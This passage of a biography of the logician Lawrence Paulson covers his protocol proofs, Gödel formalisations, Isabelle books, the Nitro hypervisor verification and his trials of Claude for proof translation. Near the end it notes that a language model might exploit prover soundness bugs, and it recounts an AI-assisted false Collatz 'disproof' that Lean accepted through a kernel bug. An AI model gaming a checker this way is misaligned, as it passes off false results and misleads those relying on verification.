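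The method also led Paulson to an attack on a published variant of another protocol, Otway-Rees. Wenbo Mao and Colin Boyd had already attacked the same variant, though he did not know this at the time. His attack was more serious, since theirs repeated a nonce, so the server could detect it.

### TLS and SET

TLS, the successor to SSL, protects connections between web browsers and servers. The browser sends the server a random secret, encrypted with the server's public key. Both sides compute session keys from that secret and their nonces, then exchange "finished" messages to confirm that nobody has altered the negotiation. Paulson's model in *Inductive Analysis of the Internet Protocol TLS* (1999) needed fifteen rules instead of the usual six or seven. He left out message formats, error messages and the option of agreeing on a secret by Diffie-Hellman.

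He found no attacks. If both parties are uncompromised, the random secret stays secret and the "finished" messages are genuine. A session can also resume safely after the spy has stolen its earlier session keys. The work took six weeks. He spent two of them working out the basic message exchange from the specification, because he could not find it written down anywhere.

Verifying SET, a payment protocol from Visa and Mastercard, was a much larger undertaking. Paulson worked on it with Giampaolo Bella, a former doctoral student of his, and Fabio Massacci. The documentation ran to over 1,000 pages and, according to their paper *An Overview of the Verification of SET*, did not specify which security properties to prove.

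SET was designed to hide a customer's card details from the shop and the purchases from the bank, while assuring both that they were dealing with the same transaction. It did this with a "dual signature". The customer computed one hash of the order and another of the payment details, and signed the two together. A hash is a fingerprint of data that does not reveal the original. The shop received the order and the hash of the payment details, and the bank received the payment details and the hash of the order, so each could check the signature without seeing the other half.

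In *Verifying the SET Purchase Protocols*, Bella, Massacci and Paulson (2005) proved that the protocols mostly work and that card details remain confidential. But they could not prove that the customer had chosen the payment gateway, the bank's agent, that received those details. In their model, the purchase request repeats the amount nine times but never names the gateway. A dishonest shop and gateway could therefore put a payment through a different gateway without the customer's consent. They considered this flaw minor because a criminal gateway would gain more by quietly collecting card numbers.

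They estimated that the whole project took about six man-years, and thought that SET was near the limit of what their method could handle. The subgoals in Isabelle were sometimes hundreds of lines long. SET did not last, and Paulson later called it "late, unlamented".

All these proofs concern abstract models in which nobody can break the encryption. Paulson learned how much this assumption matters from a protocol by John Bull that distributes keys along a chain of participants. After correcting one flaw in the design, he proved that the keys stay secret. Peter Ryan and Steve Schneider then showed that the original protocol was insecure because it encrypted two keys by combining each with the same hash value. An eavesdropper could cancel the hash, and anyone who obtained one key could work out the rest. Paulson's model could not represent this mistake because it assumed perfect encryption.

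He has also pointed out that the proofs were "not at the level of code or bits", and that faulty implementations did appear. In *Computational Logic* (2017), he defended the assumption of perfect encryption, arguing that attackers can break many systems without defeating the cipher. But he called it a misconception that formal proof removes the need for testing.

### The axiom of choice

Paulson's other large body of proofs was in mathematical logic and began with Isabelle/ZF. Under the axiom of choice, every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one element from each. In *Mechanizing Set Theory* (1996), Paulson and Grabczewski proved that twenty formulations of the axiom are equivalent. In 2003 Paulson published a formal version of Kurt Gödel's theorem, announced in 1938, that if the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms are consistent, they remain consistent when the axiom of choice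 is added.

Gödel's proof constructs a restricted universe of sets, called L. It starts from nothing, and at each stage adds only those sets that a formula can define from the sets already there. The proof then has two main parts:

1. L satisfies the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, together with the statement "every set is constructible", meaning that every set belongs to L.
2. That statement implies the axiom of choice. Formulas can be put in order, so the sets they define can be too, and a choice function can pick the first element of each set.

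A contradiction from the axiom of choice would therefore give a contradiction in the original axioms.

Gödel's argument is difficult to formalize because it is partly about set theory itself. On paper, a mathematician can take any formula and restrict it to L, so that "for all sets" becomes "for all sets in L". Isabelle/ZF works inside set theory and has no general way to refer to its own formulas, so Paulson had to write restricted versions of the concepts he needed and prove that they kept their meaning in L.

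In *The Relative Consistency of the Axiom of Choice Mechanized Using Isabelle/ZF* (2003), Paulson described the result as unusually long and not entirely satisfactory, because two parts of the proof do not fit together. Joining them requires the principle that whatever follows from the axioms also holds in L, which is a fact about proofs. He thought only formalising the logic itself could close the gap.

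Paulson regards this as the high point of his work in set theory, though "incomprehensible to most people". *First steps towards a formalization of Forcing* (2018) builds on it to formalise forcing, the technique Paul Cohen used to show that the other axioms do not imply the axiom of choice.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply to any consistent formal system that has a mechanical test for its axioms and can express enough arithmetic. The first theorem is that some true statement has no proof in the system. The second is that the system cannot prove its own consistency.

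Natarajan Shankar, Russell O'Connor and John Harrison had already checked versions of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem by machine. Paulson completed proofs of both incompleteness theorems in Isabelle/HOL in 2013. On his home page, he calls his proof of the second theorem the first with machine assistance. *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2014) qualifies that claim with "apparently".

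Both theorems depend on encoding formulas and proofs as objects that the system can prove things about. For the first, it is largely enough to show from outside the system that the encoding works. The second also requires the system to prove facts about its own notion of proof, for example that B is provable if A and "A implies B" are. This means constructing proofs in a very basic calculus, which Gödel took great trouble to avoid doing.

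Paulson reduced the labour by following a 2003 proof by Stanisław Świerczkowski. Gödel had encoded formulas as numbers, which requires a good deal of number theory inside the calculus. Świerczkowski instead used hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose elements are also hereditarily finite. These sets can represent pairs and sequences directly, so a formula can be encoded as a set built from the sets for its parts. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2015) explains that the theory of these sets is exactly as strong as ordinary arithmetic, since each can interpret the other. Paulson could also adapt many definitions and theorems from Isabelle/ZF. Bound variables needed one treatment for reasoning about formulas and another for encoding them.

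### MetiTarski

MetiTarski is a separate automatic prover for inequalities that involve functions such as sine, cosine and logarithm. Such inequalities arise when verifying systems that interact with the physical world. According to his curriculum vitae, Paulson did most of the design and programming, with help from Behzad Akbarpour.

The program replaces each special function with a simpler bound. For example, to prove that sin x is greater than x/2 whenever x is greater than 0 and at most 1:

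1. For positive x, sin x is at least x − x³/6. It is therefore enough to prove that x − x³/6 is greater than x/2.
2. This simplifies to x² < 3, which is true throughout the range.

MetiTarski combines Metis, the prover that Sledgehammer uses, with QEPCAD, a program that can in principle decide any statement about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. Metis searches for suitable bounds, and QEPCAD decides the polynomial inequalities. QEPCAD's running time can grow enormously with the number of variables, so the method works best on problems with few variables. MetiTarski also relies on QEPCAD's answers without checking them through a proof kernel like Isabelle's.

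### ALEXANDRIA and the mathematicians

Paulson's last large project before he retired was ALEXANDRIA, which ran for six years from 2017 with €2.4 million from the European Research Council. It aimed to make proof assistants useful to research mathematicians. The team included Anthony Bordg, Angeliki Koutsoukou-Argyraki, Wenda Li and Yiannos Stathopoulos, and Chelsea Edmonds worked with them as a doctoral student.

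Bordg, Paulson and Li formalised Grothendieck's schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry. Some had thought that doing so would need dependent types. Edmonds, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson formalised Szemerédi's regularity lemma, that the points of any large network can be divided into a limited number of groups so that the links between most pairs of groups look random. They used it to prove Roth's theorem, that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains three that are equally spaced.

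In a 2023 keynote lecture, Paulson said the project's main lesson was that existing tools seem able to handle even advanced results that draw on several fields. The work was still laborious. In his 2022 talk, Paulson complained about long proofs of routine steps, such as rearranging a sum or shifting its index, and asked whether machine learning could learn these steps from similar proofs. Isabelle's public archive then held nearly 3.4 million lines of proof to train on. He also argued that formal proofs must be readable, so that people can check what they mean and repair them when definitions change.

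Most mathematicians had taken little interest in such work. Paulson remembers that many of them regarded computers with near contempt, and that one person assumed his set theory covered only finite sets. He credits the change since then mainly to Kevin Buzzard, who promoted Lean tirelessly and recruited "a veritable army" to formalise mathematics in it. Paulson thinks ALEXANDRIA alone would have had little effect on how mathematicians work. He followed Buzzard's example by starting a blog, but admits that it has not had the same impact.

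## Cambridge posts, books, honours and work since retirement

### Posts at Cambridge and Munich

When the LCF grant ended, Paulson stayed at Cambridge for the rest of his academic career. His full curriculum vitae (Paulson, *Lawrence Charles Paulson FRS*, 2025) lists these posts:

| Years | Post | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–93 | Assistant Director of Research | Lisp, ML, functional programming |
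| 1993–98 | University Lecturer | Logic programming, software engineering, lambda calculus |
| 1998–2002 | Reader in Computational Logic | Various duties |
| 2002–24 | Professor of Computational Logic | Logic and Proof, Interactive Formal Verification |
| 2024– | Emeritus Professor | Retired from lecturing |

Assistant Director of Research was a permanent academic post, despite its administrative title. Paulson dates his appointment to 1984 on his home page, but a shorter curriculum vitae of his, *Larry Paulson*, and Clare College's page, also titled *Larry Paulson*, give 1983. 1983 is therefore more likely, though Paulson may have supplied the date in both places. The Clare page also gives his title as emeritus professor, but the biography below it still describes him as a serving professor, as do some other reference pages.

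Paulson has been a fellow of Clare College since 1987. As its Director of Studies in Computer Science, he admits the college's computer science students and is responsible for their individual tuition. He kept this role when he retired from lecturing. In 2003 he won the Pilkington Prize, a Cambridge teaching award. To his surprise, his most popular publication is his 1997 lecture notes on software engineering.

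The Technical University of Munich, where Nipkow's group develops Isabelle, gave him the honorary title of Distinguished Affiliated Professor in 2006. His inaugural lecture there was about the search for greater automation.

### Standard ML and the four books

By the early 1980s ML had spread beyond LCF and split into several dialects. Milner proposed a common language, Standard ML, and Paulson, one of many contributors, served on the committee that designed it. David MacQueen designed the module system, and Milner, Mads Tofte and Robert Harper wrote the formal definition, published in 1990. Paulson also co-wrote *The ML Handbook* (1985) with Milner, Gordon, Huet and others.

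His main contribution to the language's success was probably a textbook, *ML for the Working Programmer* (1991). It teaches functional programming, in which a program consists mostly of functions that compute new values instead of commands that change stored ones. The following short program, in the style the book teaches, defines a type of logical formulas and a function that lists the basic statements in a formula:

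```
datatype prop = Atom of string
              | And of prop * prop
              | Imp of prop * prop;

fun atoms (Atom s)     = [s]
  | atoms (And (p, q)) = atoms p @ atoms q
  | atoms (Imp (p, q)) = atoms p @ atoms q;
```

A formula is a named statement, an "and" of two formulas, or an "implies" of two formulas. The function has one equation for each case, and the symbol @ joins two lists. The programmer need not declare the function's type, because the compiler works out that it turns a formula into a list of names. The compiler also warns the programmer if a case is missing.

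Programs like this are easy to reason about. To prove something about *atoms* for every formula, it is enough to prove it for named statements, and then for formulas built with "and" and "implies", assuming it holds for their parts. One chapter of the book covers such proofs, and others cover lists, trees, modules and the parts of ML that do change stored values.

Much of the book also prepares the reader to write a theorem prover. One chapter explains infinite lists, whose elements the program computes only when it needs them. Isabelle's tactics return their alternative results in this form, so the prover can try the first without computing the rest. The final chapter presents a small prover for first-order logic, with tactics and tacticals in the style of LCF.

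The second edition (1996) was updated for a new standard library and introduced modules earlier. Paulson calls the book "highly successful" and says it has been translated into two other languages. Standard ML never became a major industrial language, so most of the book's readers were probably students and researchers.

The other three books each teach a prover that Paulson had worked on:

- ***Logic and Computation* (1987)** teaches Cambridge LCF. The first half covers formal logic, Scott's theory of computation and induction, and the second covers the system itself, including tactics and rewriting. Much of the material on tactics also applied to HOL.
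- ***Isabelle: A Generic Theorem Prover* (1994)** brings together an introduction, a reference manual and a guide to the object-logics, which Paulson had issued as separate reports. Isar later made much of it out of date.
- ***Isabelle/HOL* (2002)**, with Nipkow and Wenzel, is a tutorial. It starts with functional programs and proofs about them, moves on to logic and sets, and includes a chapter on verifying the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

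### Doctoral students

Paulson's CV lists 23 doctoral students, two of whom won national awards for their dissertations. Andrew Gordon, who finished in 1992, wrote about input and output in functional languages. He later worked at Microsoft Research and, with Martín Abadi, devised the spi calculus, a notation for describing and analysing cryptographic protocols. Jacques Fleuriot, who finished in 1999, used Isabelle to check arguments from Newton's *Principia*, which treat geometrical quantities as infinitely small. He went on to work on mechanised reasoning at Edinburgh.

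Several of Paulson's students applied machine learning to proof. James Bridge, who finished in 2010, trained a program to choose the search strategy most likely to solve a given problem. Wenda Li, who finished in 2018 and then joined ALEXANDRIA, published a benchmark called IsarStep in 2021 with Paulson and two others. IsarStep removes an intermediate statement from an Isabelle proof and tests whether a neural network can supply it.

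Paulson also managed the project in which Christoph Benzmüller developed LEO-II, an automatic prover for higher-order logic. LEO-II won its category in the 2010 world championship for automatic provers, in which Isabelle came third.

### Honours

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, elected Paulson a fellow in 2008. He says it was for "contributions to theorem provers and verification techniques".

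In 2017 the Royal Society elected him a fellow, and he received the Herbrand Award for Distinguished Contributions to Automated Reasoning. In his acceptance speech, he gave his impressions of automatic proof "from the interactive world", his own area of work.

*Extending Sledgehammer with SMT Solvers*, a 2011 paper by Blanchette, Böhme and Paulson, won the Skolem Award in 2021. The award is for papers from the Conference on Automated Deduction that have remained influential. SMT solvers combine logical search with built-in reasoning about subjects such as arithmetic. When the three connected them to Sledgehammer, the best SMT solver outperformed the best conventional prover on most of their tests. This was part of the development that Blanchette and Böhme led at Munich, so the award honours their work at least as much as Paulson's.

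### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Before he worked on any commercial software, Paulson wrote about it in letters to the ACM's magazine, including "What Liability for Faulty Software?" (2012) and "Abolish Software Warranty Disclaimers" (2015). Since 2024 he has been an Amazon Scholar in the automated reasoning group of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business.

AWS runs many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer. A program called a hypervisor divides the computer among them, and a mistake in it could let one customer read another's data. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program, written in Rust, that sits beneath the rest of Amazon's hypervisor, which must go through the engine to reach a customer's memory, processor registers or devices.

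The engine exercises control mainly through translation tables. Each virtual machine uses its own memory addresses, and the tables convert these into real locations in the computer. If the tables of two machines never lead to the same private location, neither machine can read or alter the other's private memory.

Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced about 260,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL models and proofs, which establish three properties:

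- **Functional correctness:** each operation does what its specification requires. It also finishes, and causes no runtime or memory errors.
- **Confidentiality:** suppose two runs start in the same way except for one virtual machine's private data. An outside observer sees no difference between them, apart from information that the machine is allowed to release.
- **Integrity:** an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other one unchanged.

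To prove these properties, the team defined μRust, a restricted version of Rust, and gave it an exact meaning inside Isabelle. They wrote the specifications in separation logic, which let them reason about one region of memory without considering the others. Their automation works backwards through the code, from the result the specification requires to the conditions that must hold beforehand. For example, if x must be greater than 5 after the command "add 1 to x", it must be greater than 4 before the command. The remaining task is to prove that those conditions hold at the start. The team used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, for the locks that coordinate simultaneous operations.

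According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, AWS chose Isabelle for its balance of expressiveness, automation, readability and scale. Isabelle's configurable parser let the team use much of Rust's notation in their specifications. An ordinary laptop could check the whole proof in half an hour.

According to the announcement, the proof covered "all operations", but later accounts give it a narrower scope. Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported at a 2026 conference that the proof had grown to about 330,000 lines and covered the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, various utilities and some error handling. They had not yet verified how attached devices are managed or interrupts are handled. Saidi notes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs also assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. He calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor.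 Academic researchers had already verified a hypervisor called SeKVM, which Mulligan credits as an inspiration, so Saidi's claim depends on the word "cloud".

Saidi wrote that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs. The underlying framework, AutoCorrode, is already public. *AutoCorrode software verification framework for Isabelle/HOL* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2025) has ten authors, including Paulson. The project took him beyond his protocol proofs because it dealt with actual code.

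### Experiments with AI

Paulson's early comments on machine learning were cautious. In his 2023 recollections of Stanford, he described MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed bacterial infections using about 600 rules obtained from doctors. It could show which rules had led to an answer, and people could trace those rules back to the doctors. He wrote that machine learning avoids the labour of collecting rules and can draw on far more knowledge, but loses "this accountability".

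In July 2025 Paulson tried the free version of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, on a task that had once taken him most of an hour. He did not ask it to translate the accompanying proof, which was long and complicated, and said he would be surprised if it could (Paulson 2025, *DeepSeek experiment*). He thought such tools might already be useful for jobs like finding duplicate material in Isabelle's libraries.

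Within a year he was using AI to translate whole proofs. Two of his colleagues on the Nitro project, Hanno Becker and Dominic Mulligan, had built tools that let a language model edit proofs inside Isabelle and read the prover's output. In *AI and Isabelle*, a 2026 workshop talk, Paulson described trying these tools with Anthropic's model Claude.

The best-documented trial involved Feuerbach's theorem. Every triangle has a "nine-point circle", which passes through the midpoints of its sides and six other special points. The theorem is that this circle just touches four others. One lies inside the triangle and touches all three sides, while the other three lie outside it, each touching one side and the extensions of the other two. Paulson gave Claude, piece by piece, a proof written for John Harrison's prover, HOL Light.

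Claude translated most of the proof automatically, though it needed hints, including the goals that HOL Light displayed at various points. But the proof grew from 214 lines to nearly 1,500. Some of the growth was justified, because HOL Light has tactics that silently move a triangle to a convenient position, with one corner at zero and one side along an axis, whereas the Isabelle version had to spell these movements out. Much of the rest was needless calculation. Paulson had cut the proof to 900 lines by the time of the talk, and Paulson (2026), in *Feuerbach's Theorem*, got it below 750, mostly by hand. Isabelle could check even the long version in five seconds.

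The optional stopping theorem went more smoothly. It concerns games of chance and implies that a gambler who bets on fair coin tosses and must stop by the hundredth cannot expect a profit, whatever rule he uses to decide when to quit. The version Claude translated from Lean covers games that are fair or favourable to the player. The translation needed two entries from Lean's mathematical library and took only hours, with no human help. Paulson commented, "I have no idea whether it is correct". Isabelle could check the proof, so the obvious risk was that the definitions or the statement of the theorem had changed meaning in translation.

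Other trials gave mixed results:

- Paulson obtained a proof of Urysohn's metrisation theorem, a standard result in topology, simply by pasting in a textbook proof a few lines at a time.
- Proving that the Ramsey number R(3,6) is 18 was much harder. This means that among any 18 people there are either three who all know each other or six who are all strangers, and that 17 people are not enough. Showing that 17 are not enough requires reading a diagram, and he did not try it.
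- For the isoperimetric theorem, that a circle encloses the largest area for a given perimeter, he and Claude worked together. He stopped it when it went wrong, gave it hints and did some parts himself.

Paulson found that Claude followed Isabelle's conventions and wrote idiomatic, structured proofs, but that these were often repetitive and divided into needlessly small steps. It translated Lean proofs well but needed many hints for HOL Light proofs, which have less structure. He also used it to discuss and plan proofs, and to search source code for the Isabelle equivalent of a HOL Light tactic. He concluded that formalisation had become much faster and that detailed predictions would be foolish.

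### Whether anyone should read the proofs

In the same talk Paulson asked what people should do with their "heaps of machine-generated proofs". He compared them with the output of early compilers. In the 1950s programmers stopped writing machine code by hand and ran what the compiler produced without looking at it. Mathematicians could treat AI proofs the same way and rely on the checker.

Paulson rejected this comparison. A compiler starts from a precise program, whereas a mathematical text has gaps and errors. A formal proof, unlike machine code, can be readable. A language model might also exploit a soundness bug in the prover. He added that people demand more from a proof than "computer says OK". He therefore wanted people to inspect the proofs and make them readable, and suggested Sledgehammer as an easy way to replace long-winded passages.

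Much of the case for trusting the checker comes from the LCF tradition, in which a language model is just another untrusted tactic if the kernel is sound. People still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. For example, *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) described an AI translation of part of a topology textbook that produced 78,277 lines of Isabelle in 19 working days. A specialist could realistically check its 182 definitions, but reading all the proofs would take far longer. In Paulson's experience, mistakes in models and axioms spoil far more work than soundness bugs do, which is a reason to spend the time on the definitions.

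Proof checkers also had a good record. Paulson said in a 2016 discussion that he knew of no published machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false (quoted by Carneiro, 2016, in *Talk on Formal Verification*). The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein observed that people with enough confidence in proof checkers were already "happily letting LLMs write proofs" (Bernstein, 2026). He pointed to translations of textbook proofs into HOL Light, which has survived especially thorough audits.

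The two sides partly want different things from a proof. A reliable checker and careful definitions may be enough for people who only want to know that a theorem is true, or that a hypervisor meets its specification. Readability matters more when people want to learn why a theorem holds or maintain its proof.

Paulson's warning about soundness bugs was soon followed by a real case. The Collatz conjecture predicts that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. It relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, according to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a plain contradiction, and the developers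 issued a fix within an hour of his report. Days before the "disproof", they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model (Lean, 2026).

Paulson discussed the false proof in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He noted that Nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted it, so checking with a second program was not enough. The quick correction is somewhat reassuring, but people scrutinise a claim to have settled a famous problem more closely than they would an obscure lemma in a long AI-written proof. Paulson said he was not gloating, since people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and for all he knew "a new and monstrous bug" would turn up the next day.
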